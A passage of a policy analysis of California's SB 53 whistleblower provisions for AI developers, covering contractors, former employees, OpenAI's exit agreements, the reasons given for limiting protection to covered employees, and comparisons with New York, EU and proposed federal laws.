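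Outsiders can keep their identity confidential more easily than they can contest the loss of a contract. All incident reports made through this system are exempt from public records requests, whether or not they come from developers. Outsiders who know of a violation can also use the Attorney General's hotline, which initially keeps reports confidential. Neither protection helps much if only two people outside the company ever had access to the model, because the company could easily guess who made the report.

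A contractor has better defenses if the developer sues her over a report than if it ends her contract. California's law against suits that punish people for speaking to the government, section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure, applies regardless of employment status. She can ask the court to strike the lawsuit at the start, and the developer must then show that its claim has at least minimal merit. If it can't, it must pay her legal fees. A clear confidentiality agreement might be enough to meet that standard, particularly if she reported a danger rather than a violation. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets also covers contractors and consultants who report a suspected violation.

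## Workers who have left the company

Neither SB 53 nor SB 1047 mentions former employees. SB 53's ban on retaliation, Section 1107.1, refers throughout to "a covered employee". The Legislature's final text of SB 1047 refers to "an employee", and the Labor Code definition it borrowed, reprinted in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1132.4* (2023), uses the present tense ("performs services"). A 2021–22 bill on whistleblowers in state government, reproduced by the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, gave lawmakers a model for broader wording. It includes "a former employee who met the criteria of this subdivision during their employment".

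The omission makes little difference to a worker who is fired for reporting a danger, but it matters much more to one who reports after leaving, or whose old company punishes her after she has left. The table assumes that the worker was employed in California and reported to the Attorney General.

| Situation | SB 53 (covered employees only) | Section 1102.5 (reports of violations only) | What no court appears to have settled |
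|---|---|---|---|
| Reports while employed, then dismissed | Protected | Protected | Nothing specific to former staff |
| Reports only after leaving | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Whether "employee" includes a former one |
| Reports while employed, punished after leaving | Probably protected | Probably protected | Whether a lawsuit or a bad reference counts as retaliation |
| New employer punishes the earlier report | Not protected | Protected | Whether a worker who reported a danger has any other claim |

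### Dismissed for a report made on the job

A tester who is fired after warning the Attorney General can still sue for retaliation, even though she is a former employee by then. Otherwise, the ban on retaliation could never apply to a dismissal.

Section 1107.1 also lets her ask for a temporary court order, which could put her back at work while the case continues. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the text, she only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the ban. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and the order stays in force if the company appeals.

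Most of the AI researchers who became known for their warnings resigned, which makes a retaliation claim much harder. Justia's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection*, the standard jury instruction for section 1102.5, covers *constructive discharge*, in which an employer forces a worker to resign. But in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), the state Supreme Court held that working conditions must be so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had to quit, and that one poor performance review was not enough. A researcher who leaves because her managers ignored her warnings would almost certainly fail this test.

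A worker generally has one year from the retaliation to file a complaint with the Labor Commissioner, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

### Reporting for the first time after leaving

The tester might instead resign in March and write to the Attorney General in April. Anyone may send such a letter. The company can no longer fire her, but it could still sue her for breach of confidentiality, cancel her shares or warn other employers about her.

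On the most natural reading, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 forbids this, because she was not an employee when she made the report. Her best precedent is *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), a federal discrimination case. After Shell fired Charles Robinson, he filed a discrimination charge, and he then claimed that Shell had given him a bad reference because of the charge. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that "employees" in the federal ban on retaliation included former employees.

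California courts need not follow *Robinson* when they interpret state law. They read worker protections broadly, but within limits. In *Brown v. City of Inglewood* (2025), the state Supreme Court held that an elected city treasurer was not an employee under section 1102.5, as Littler's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* describes. The company could also point out that section 1102.5 mentions "former employment" only to stop a new employer from punishing a worker for a report made at a previous job.

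The tester's argument is even weaker under SB 53, because someone who has resigned is no longer "responsible for" any of the developer's risks. A covered employee who wants to report a danger and resign should therefore report it before her last day.

### Punished after leaving

A tester who reports in March, resigns in April and is retaliated against in June has a much better case, because she was a covered employee when she made the report. Section 1107.1 itself uses "covered employee" for people who may already have lost their jobs, for example when it lets them seek an injunction. *Robinson* relied on similar evidence: the federal statute let courts reinstate "employees", which makes sense only for people who have left. If the ban on retaliation ended with the job, a company could also avoid it by waiting until she left.

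The company might cite *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025), in which the US Supreme Court held that a retired firefighter could not sue over her retirement benefits under a ban on disability discrimination. But that ban protects people who can do a job they hold or want, and SB 53 has no such wording.

A former worker would also have to show that what the company did to her counts as retaliation. Section 1102.5 claims require an "adverse employment action", and courts might treat the three most likely punishments differently.

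Loss of equity is the clearest example of retaliation against a former worker, because the shares were part of her pay. The San Francisco Public Press criticized SB 53 for not mentioning equity, but section 1107.1 forbids retaliation of any kind and doesn't list salary either. The article also treats the clause on falling share prices as a limit on what a whistleblower can recover, although that clause only helps define catastrophic risk. A former worker has a good claim to vested shares, meaning those she had already met the conditions for keeping. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state Supreme Court held that an employer could lawfully keep restricted stock from a worker who quit before it vested, so to claim unvested shares she would have to show that she lost them because of the report and not because she resigned.

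A company's lawsuit against a former employee is less clearly an employment action. Whether or not a court treats the suit as retaliation, she can use California's law against suits that punish people for speaking to the government, which also protects contractors.

An older statute expressly protects former employees from false references. Section 1050 of the Labor Code makes it a crime to use a misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting a job, and section 1054 lets the worker sue for triple damages. Neither section helps if the reference is true. If a manager truthfully tells a rival company that a former employee "reported us to the Attorney General," the worker would need to rely on SB 53 or section 1102.5.

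Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, said in 2023 that after Google fired her, she was terrified she would never get another job in tech.

### A new employer that punishes an old report

Under Section 1102.5(d), as reprinted by FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for having exercised her rights "in any former employment". For example, a software company that learns its new engineer once reported an AI developer for skipping a promised test can't fire her for it. A state university's workplace notice, CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, also includes the rule, so some workers will have seen it.

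Subdivision (d) protects "an employee", which may not include someone the company refused to hire. Section 98.6 protects "any employee or applicant for employment", in the bill text reproduced by LegiPlex (2023), but this protection, like the 90-day presumption in the same section, probably doesn't extend to reports under SB 53. An applicant who reported only a danger therefore can't count on it.

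SB 53 does not protect a worker from retaliation by a new employer for a danger she reported in an earlier job, even if the new employer is also a frontier developer. The law forbids "a frontier developer" to retaliate for a report that "the frontier developer's activities" are dangerous. A tester who warned about one company's model and then moved to a rival made no report about the rival's activities.

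A worker whose new employer fires her over a report she made at her old company might try a *Tameny* claim, for dismissal in violation of public policy. Seyfarth describes *Silguero v. Creteguard* (2010), in which a company fired a saleswoman after her previous employer told it about an agreement that barred her from sales work for 18 months. The agreement was invalid under California law, and the Court of Appeal reinstated her *Tameny* claim against the new employer. An engineer who had reported a violation could make the same argument, relying on section 1102.5(d). The argument is much weaker for a tester who had reported a danger, because no California statute gives her a right against the new employer.

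### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to agree never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which made up much of their pay. The practice came to light after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, wrote about it online. He believed his refusal had cost him millions of dollars.

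Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known of the provisions. Leaked documents that authorized them appeared to carry his signature. OpenAI told current and former employees that it would not enforce the provisions and promised to remove them from its exit paperwork.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws concentrate on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

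- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop withholding vested pay to punish it;
- let current and former employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- allow open criticism, provided that it protects trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks publicly after other routes have failed.

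Two weeks later, the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1047 opened with a quotation from the letter. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, described the exit agreements to a Senate Judiciary hearing on 17 September 2024. He said that employees who refused to sign them would lose all their equity, and that those who signed had "to effectively not criticize the company".

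SB 53 partly answers the letter's first two requests, and only for covered employees. Its anonymous internal channel, for example, is not open to people who have left. (A tester who files a report there and then resigns may still be entitled to monthly updates, because the law promises them to "the person who made the disclosure".)

### Exit agreements under SB 53

SB 53's ban on contracts that block protected reports applies to an exit agreement that a tester signs while still on the payroll, because the agreement binds a covered employee from the moment she signs. A term the law prohibited when she signed should not become enforceable once she leaves.

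The ban is less certain to apply if she signs after her last day. The company could argue that the contract was with a former employee and covered reports she would make as one. She could answer that this reading would let any developer avoid the ban by delaying the signature, and that courts must read SB 53 liberally. No court appears to have decided this question. If her argument failed, she could still rely on the rule that private agreements can't override laws made for a public reason, though that rule is stronger for reports of violations than for reports of dangers.

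SB 53's ban on enforcing contracts that block the reports it protects also covers contracts signed before 2026. A separate subdivision covers reports protected by section 1102.5, such as telling a state agency about a tax violation, but it forbids only entering into contracts that block those reports, not enforcing existing ones.

Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code also limits non-disparagement terms directly. It forbids employers to put a term in a separation agreement that stops a worker from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct she reasonably believes is unlawful. A non-disparagement term that restricts what she can say about workplace conditions must include a sentence preserving this right. The section applies whatever her job is and whomever she tells, so it covers an interview with a newspaper. It exempts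 negotiated settlements of claims that a worker has already filed. Courts have not clearly settled whether breaking SB 53, for example by misleading the public about a model, is an unlawful act "in the workplace".

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adds a federal protection, but only for reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. It forbids anyone to impede such reports, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule.

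These laws would still allow much of what OpenAI did. Suppose a developer's exit agreement lets a former tester report to the government and discuss unlawful conduct, but otherwise bans her for life from criticizing the company. She has concluded, as Kokotajlo had, that the company can't be trusted with more powerful models, but she knows of no broken law. SB 53 does not stop the company from enforcing the ban if she says this publicly. Departing OpenAI employees avoid such terms mainly because the company dropped them under pressure.

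SB 53 bans contracts that prevent reports, but it does not ban contracts that settle claims. A dismissed tester who accepts severance pay in return for a general release of claims will therefore usually lose her right to sue over the dismissal, though she can still report to the Attorney General.

### Speaking to the press or the public

SB 53 and Section 1102.5 protect only reports to the recipients they list. Neither protects a worker for reporting to a journalist, posting a warning online or publishing a resignation letter, even when the company has broken the law.

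The lists may even exclude Congress. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not define "federal authority" and that the term may not include members of Congress. Section 1102.5 protects testimony to a public body that is holding a hearing, but only if it concerns violations of the law. So if a covered employee today gave the Senate a warning like Saunders's about a danger that breaks no law, her protection would depend on how a court interpreted "federal authority."

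SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner publish an employee's complaint, with confidential details removed, if doing so served the public interest. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to share reports within government, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and exempts them from public records requests.

Two researchers left AI companies in February 2026 and then spoke publicly. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a resignation letter warning that the world was "in peril" from AI and other crises. His work had included defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so he was probably a covered employee, and SB 53 would have protected him if he had sent a specific warning to the Attorney General while he still worked there, but it did not protect the letter. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and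 wrote a New York Times essay criticizing its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She objected to the use of people's private conversations to influence them, which is far from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the law would not have protected her even if she had sent the essay to the Attorney General while she was an employee.

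## The reasons for the limit and the case against it

The people who wrote SB 53 do not appear to have explained publicly why only covered employees can safely report a danger that breaks no law. Soon after the bill passed, the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Scott Wiener about the late amendments, and he said he could not recall the details. The outlet then asked his office who was involved, and a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and interest groups had sent to other committees, but withheld direct communications with Wiener or his staff under an exemption that allowed but did not require this.

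The reasons on record for the limit come from groups outside the legislature. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, has cited concerns about misuse and trade secrets. Three trade groups that opposed the bill argued that existing law was enough. The Institute for Law & AI, an outside analyst, thinks limiting protection to certain workers will lead to better-informed reports.

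### What legislators heard

The amended bill went back to the Assembly privacy committee on 11 September 2025. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), does not mention the limit. Wiener went through the amendments one by one, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the $1 million penalty, but the only change to the whistleblower rules he mentioned was their extension to smaller models. He later told the committee's vice chair that an AI lab worker who saw a danger to the public should be able to speak up without fearing retribution.

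The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, praised the protection for "individuals in these companies" and said she believed it had been in the bill from the start. Every version had protected reports of catastrophic danger, but earlier versions protected any employee who made one. Nobody at the hearing pointed out the difference, and the committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1.

Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, came closest to explaining the limit. He testified that the last amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders over "good faith concerns about large developers", but he did not say who had asked for which changes. Wiener's staff told the Public Press that the senator had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Neither fact shows who proposed the limit.

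The administration had a strong bargaining position because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, SB 1047. In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, he criticized that bill for concentrating on the largest models regardless of how people used them, but he didn't mention whistleblowers.

### Misuse of the protections

Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, gave the fullest explanation of the limit in an interview with the San Francisco Public Press. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm that protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that if too many people had the protections, many more might use them "in an unfair way to the companies". Gandhi supported the bill and was partly relaying the companies' worries.

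Gandhi gave no example of unfair use, but an engineer who expected to lose her job in a June layoff could send the Attorney General an inflated warning in May. If the company then dismissed her, she could sue, and the company would bear much of the burden of proof. Some companies would pay her to settle. Protecting more workers would increase the number who might try this.

The limit does little to stop a worker from making a protected complaint, because she can already allege that the company broke a promise in its safety framework. Section 1102.5 protects that allegation whatever her job is. She may also get the 90-day presumption of retaliation, which she might not get for reporting a danger.

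A defender of the limit could reply that a false alarm about a danger is harder to expose than a false claim of a violation. A company can produce the results of a test it is accused of skipping, but it can't easily show that an employee had no grounds to fear a catastrophe. This reply has some merit, but the engineer would still need reasonable cause for her belief, and a vague letter written to gain leverage would probably fail that test.

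The number of people who could misuse the protections is also fairly small. *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's comment on the first draft of the bill, estimates that only "hundreds or low thousands" of people would be in a position to make protected reports. That draft covered every employee of a developer. The group, which advocates for insiders at AI companies, wants broad coverage and did not explain the figure, so it is at best an informed guess. But even ten times as many people would be far fewer than the roughly 18 million whom section 1102.5 already protects when they report violations.

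### Trade secrets

Gandhi also said Encode took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers.

But SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, and it exempts reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. Before sharing a report within government, the Attorney General must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and cybersecurity. The Attorney General's yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. California's exemption does not bind federal agencies, but the federal Freedom of Information Act has its own exemption for trade secrets.

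A rival would therefore learn a secret from a protected report only if an official mishandled it or hackers stole it. In their letter to the committee, the trade groups raised a similar worry about the risk summaries that companies must file, writing that the Office of Emergency Services would have to guard sensitive information against cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. They did not argue that whistleblowers would leak secrets.

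The companies have one good argument for the limit. SB 53's protection has no exception for trade secrets, and the engineers it leaves out often know the most valuable ones. A tester may know only what a finished model can do, but a pretraining engineer knows which data went into it and how the company ran the training. If she had the same protection, she could send state officials details that a competitor would pay a great deal for.

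The risk of exposing trade secrets is a reason to protect employees on stricter terms. The Legislature could have protected every employee who reports a danger, subject to the trade secret exception that already applies when they report a violation. An engineer can usually explain, without disclosing a training method, that a model can help someone make a virus.

Protecting trade secrets is also not a reason to apply the limit to internal reports. An engineer whom SB 53 doesn't cover can be fired for warning her manager, even though she has revealed nothing to anyone outside the company.

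Protecting internal warnings might even keep more secrets inside companies. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half first reported inside their organization, but more than 80% had gone to an outsider by their last report. The study can't show how many would have kept their reports internal if their employers had listened. Still, a company that wants to hear about problems before the Attorney General does has little to gain from leaving most of its engineers unprotected when they speak to their managers.

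### Better-informed reports

The Institute for Law & AI says one advantage of the limit is that reports are better informed, because the covered employees are best placed to judge the risks. It does not claim that the drafters chose the limit for this reason.

The argument is most persuasive if the state has few people who can evaluate reports. The Institute itself warns that the Attorney General's office needs specialized expertise to deal with catastrophic AI risks. A small team would learn more from ten reports by professional testers than from a hundred by employees who had misread the evidence. The trade groups' letter adds that researchers working on new technology often disagree about what counts as a risk.

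But a person's job is a poor guide to what she knows. SB 53 protects a security engineer who guards model weights when she reports any catastrophic danger, including a biological one, although she may know nothing about viruses. A pretraining engineer with a doctorate in virology who has watched the model solve the problem has no such protection. The reasonable cause requirement screens out uninformed reports more directly, because an employee who has only heard a rumor will rarely meet it.

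An unfounded warning also does much less harm than a needed warning that nobody sends. Officials spend some hours reading the unfounded one, and the company spends some time explaining itself. The unsent warning could, by SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, concern more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

In April 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) used the same premise about expertise to argue for protecting a broad class of workers. It wrote that most government bodies can't evaluate these models properly without information from insiders, whose technical knowledge lets them recognize risks that outsiders would miss. The bill it described protected every employee.

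### Whether existing law is enough

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed any special whistleblower rules for AI. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, they argued that existing laws give everyone a clear line by protecting reports of illegal acts, and that a "specific and substantial danger" standard is too subjective.

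This is an argument against protecting anybody who reports a lawful danger, so it does not justify protecting a tester but not an engineer. The limit also did not win over the three groups. The September text they were responding to already contained it, and they still opposed the bill unless it was amended further.

The letter doesn't show that existing law covers AI safety. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover dangers that are legal, and the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't mention public health or safety. The wording the groups attributed to that act resembles a phrase in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects federal civil servants. Sarbanes-Oxley could protect an AI engineer for reporting fraud if her company had publicly traded securities and misled its investors about safety.

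Luskin, a Princeton researcher who criticized the limit, comes close to agreeing with the trade groups when she argues that California's public policy claim for wrongful dismissal already gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds. That is true for an engineer who reports a serious breach of law, but probably too optimistic for one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

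The groups' point about clarity is a better one, because an employee can compare a published promise with what the company did, while judging a danger takes expertise and some guesswork. But limiting who is covered makes the law less clear. Under the July 2025 version, an employee only had to ask whether the danger was catastrophic. Now she also has to ask whether she is a covered employee, and two colleagues working side by side may have different rights.

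### The critics' case

Two early supporters of the bill objected to the narrowing. Margaux Ewen, who directs the whistleblower protection program at The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents tech whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that it was concerning. She said the broadest possible scope best protects both whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, who had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" provisions, complained that the final text protects "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

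Both statements reflect the view that people outside safety teams also discover dangers. Encode and its co-sponsors expressed that view in the spring of 2025, in a passage that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, when they wrote that "AI researchers and engineers will likely be the first to know" if a product poses a significant risk. Five months later, Encode was supporting a bill whose protections excluded many of those engineers.

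Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, likewise write that employees see AI's risks first. One of their examples is a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Either way, the case is weak evidence against the limit on who can report, because she had a safety job. SB 53 would have been little help to her, mainly because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover child safety.

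The best-known warnings about catastrophic AI risk have come mostly from people SB 53 would probably have protected despite the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Mrinank Sharma all worked on safety or governance. The Public Press therefore has weak grounds for suggesting that many prominent insiders would have had no protection because of their jobs, although this is probably true of Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics. But engineers outside safety teams may also have seen dangers and kept quiet because they had no protection, and nobody can count how many did.

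Beri and Baker's evidence from other industries offers some support for protecting a wider class of workers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied worked for the organization they reported, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. This is unsurprising, since insiders have the information. The figures don't show how many of these insiders had safety duties.

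The critics have a stronger argument when they say that an unclear boundary deters people near it. For example, an engineer who spends part of her week filtering weapons texts out of training data has to guess whether she is covered before she writes to the Attorney General. If she wrongly guesses that she is, she may lose her job and have no claim. Luskin expects the law's qualifications to make lawsuits long and expensive. Her employer can usually afford such a lawsuit, but she may not be able to, even if she is likely to win.

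Workers also have trouble learning their rights. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* quotes an insider at an American frontier company who did not know much about its whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. The group also reports that very few of the insiders it surveyed trusted the government to act on reports quickly and competently. It gives no numbers, and because the survey was open to anyone who worked in the field, the results may overrepresent worried employees. But a worker who is reluctant to ask about the procedures will be even more reluctant to ask whether she is covered.

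One could defend the limit by saying that uncertainty also makes companies careful. A lawyer who can't tell whether the law covers an engineer may advise the company against firing her. This would protect engineers near the boundary, but they couldn't count on it when deciding whether to report.

A small class also makes anonymous reporters easier to identify, as the Institute for Law & AI warns. If only covered employees can use a company's anonymous channel, and four of them have seen a test result, a report about that result has four possible authors. Opening the channel to the 20 engineers who have also seen it would hide the author much better. (It would not help if only the testers had access to the results, and in that case the content of the report would give them away whatever the rules were.)

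SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company to try to identify the author of an anonymous report. The Institute also noticed that an employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. A covered employee with an honest but poorly founded worry can therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who she is and fires her.

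### Whom the Working Group would have protected

Both sides have cited the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group's final report came out in June 2025, and Billen told the Assembly committee that the September amendments brought the bill closer to the group's recommendations. The Public Press wrote that the group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

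*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most existing whistleblower laws cover all of an organization's employees, especially in the private sector. It calls the coverage of others, such as contractors, "a central question". Wider coverage might bring more accountability, but it would also cost more, since developers might need additional reporting channels and legal arrangements. The report does not recommend covering contractors or suggest protecting only some employees.

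The group did describe a law that leaves out some employees, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act. It does not apply to the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, but separate statutes protect the people who work there. But no other state law protects the California engineers SB 53 leaves out when they report a danger that breaks no law.

The group wrote that policymakers "may consider" protecting more than reports of broken laws. SB 53 adopted that suggestion, but only for covered employees. The Public Press's table overstates how firm the suggestion was when it says that the experts recommended protection for reporting "any safety risk".

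The AI Whistleblower Initiative disputed the group's point about cost, arguing that European law already protects a much wider range of people. Bullock and Arnold (2025) called whistleblower protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions" in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their April 2025 comments to the group. Neither criticism has much bearing on the September limit. A company that must already notify covered employees and run a channel for them would spend very little more to include the rest of its staff. Its main loss would be the right to dismiss an engineer for warning about a danger, which few companies would defend in public.

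### Laws with wider classes

Several laws older than SB 53 protect workers who report a lawful but unsafe practice, although Wiener told the Public Press that SB 53 was the first he knew of. One is section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code, which protects patients, employees and medical staff who complain about the quality of care in a hospital, even if the conditions they report break no law.

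The table compares SB 53's protection for reports of danger with laws that cover more people.

| Law | Who is protected | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Check on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Reasonable cause to believe |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual independent contractors | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific | The worker must usually try to tell the employer before the authorities, and may have to pay the employer's legal fees if her lawsuit is baseless |
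| Federal aviation statute (49 U.S.C. 42121) | Employees of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors | No | Modest legal fees for a frivolous complaint |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and the staff of contractors and suppliers | Mostly no, but it covers acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules | Penalties for knowingly false reports |
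| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to it | Reasonable belief |

New York's whistleblower law, section 740, is the most useful comparison because it covers AI companies and protects workers who report dangers that break no law. New York's Legislature originally wrote whistleblower protections for employees and contractors into its frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state relied on section 740 instead, the Public Press reported.

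Section 740 shows how a legislature can address the companies' concerns without protecting fewer workers. An employee must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to the authorities, unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably fears that the employer will destroy evidence. This gives the company a chance to fix the problem before any information is disclosed outside it.

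The aviation statute supports the critics less than they suggest. It covers more workers than SB 53 but a narrower range of reports, because it protects information about a violation, or an alleged violation, of federal safety rules. The Public Press's table lists it with laws for the rail and motor vehicle industries as protecting reports of "any safety hazard". Railroad workers can report hazardous conditions, but the aviation statute doesn't go that far. The narrower range matters less in aviation because detailed regulations govern almost everything that could bring down an aircraft, so a mechanic who sees a danger can usually point to a broken rule, while an AI engineer usually can't.

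The EU directive protects the widest class of people and has a similar limit on what they can report. It covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. The AI Whistleblower Initiative slightly overstates the directive's scope. It lists customers among the protected people, but the directive does not name them. It also writes that companies with more than 50 employees must open their internal channels to all these groups, but the directive requires channels only for a company's own workers and makes the rest optional. This second correction helps the Initiative's case against the Working Group's worry about cost, because European law protects a contractor who reports to the authorities without requiring the company to build a channel for her.

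The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do the most for the engineers whom SB 53 leaves out. It would protect them when they report an "AI security vulnerability", such as a weakness that could let foreign hackers steal a model, or an "AI violation". An AI violation includes breaking federal law or failing to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The pretraining engineer who saw that a model could help a virologist would therefore have to show that her company had handled the danger badly, but not that it had broken a law or that more than 50 people might die. Luskin notes that the bill would also void agreements that force workers into private arbitration, which SB 53 permits.

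The bill had not become law by early November 2026. Grassley tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no senator objects, but it remained pending afterward, Legal 500 reported. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Evidence on misuse and leaks

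Gandhi offered no figures for his prediction that protecting more workers would lead to more unfair reports, and the trade groups' letter cited no case of misuse. If protections for all employees had caused serious leaks in other industries, lobbyists opposing the bill would have had a strong reason to mention one.

The only direct claim on the other side comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which writes that wider coverage has not produced an overwhelming number of reports in the EU and that companies are very satisfied with their expanded channels. It cites a 2021 survey by EQS, a company that sells whistleblowing software. EU countries had until 17 December 2021 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. The survey can therefore describe channels that companies had already set up, but it can't show what happened after the directive widened the protected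 class. Companies' satisfaction with their channels is also weak evidence about how many reports were malicious.

Beri and Baker's study can't settle the question either. They drew their cases from published lists of notable whistleblowers who had succeeded, so their sample excludes unfounded and malicious reports. They found that at least 87% of these whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, but that may not be true of everyone who files a complaint.

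Some people do misuse whistleblower programs that offer large rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their tips lead to, and almost anyone may apply. In 2021 it permanently barred two people who had filed hundreds of frivolous claims for awards. SB 53 offers no reward, so a dishonest employee of an AI company would gain at most some protection against dismissal and a chance at a settlement.

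New York could provide much better evidence. Until January 2022, section 740 protected only employees, and only if they reported an actual violation of law that endangered the public. The state then extended it to former employees and independent contractors, and to reports of dangers that involve no violation of law. A researcher could compare how often courts found claims baseless, or employers complained of leaked secrets, in lawsuits before and after the change. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

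The California Attorney General's yearly totals of reports will not do much to settle the dispute over the limit. If the totals are low, supporters of the limit may say the law is working without attracting too many complaints, and critics may say it has frightened people off. The totals will not include warnings that engineers outside the protected class decided not to send.
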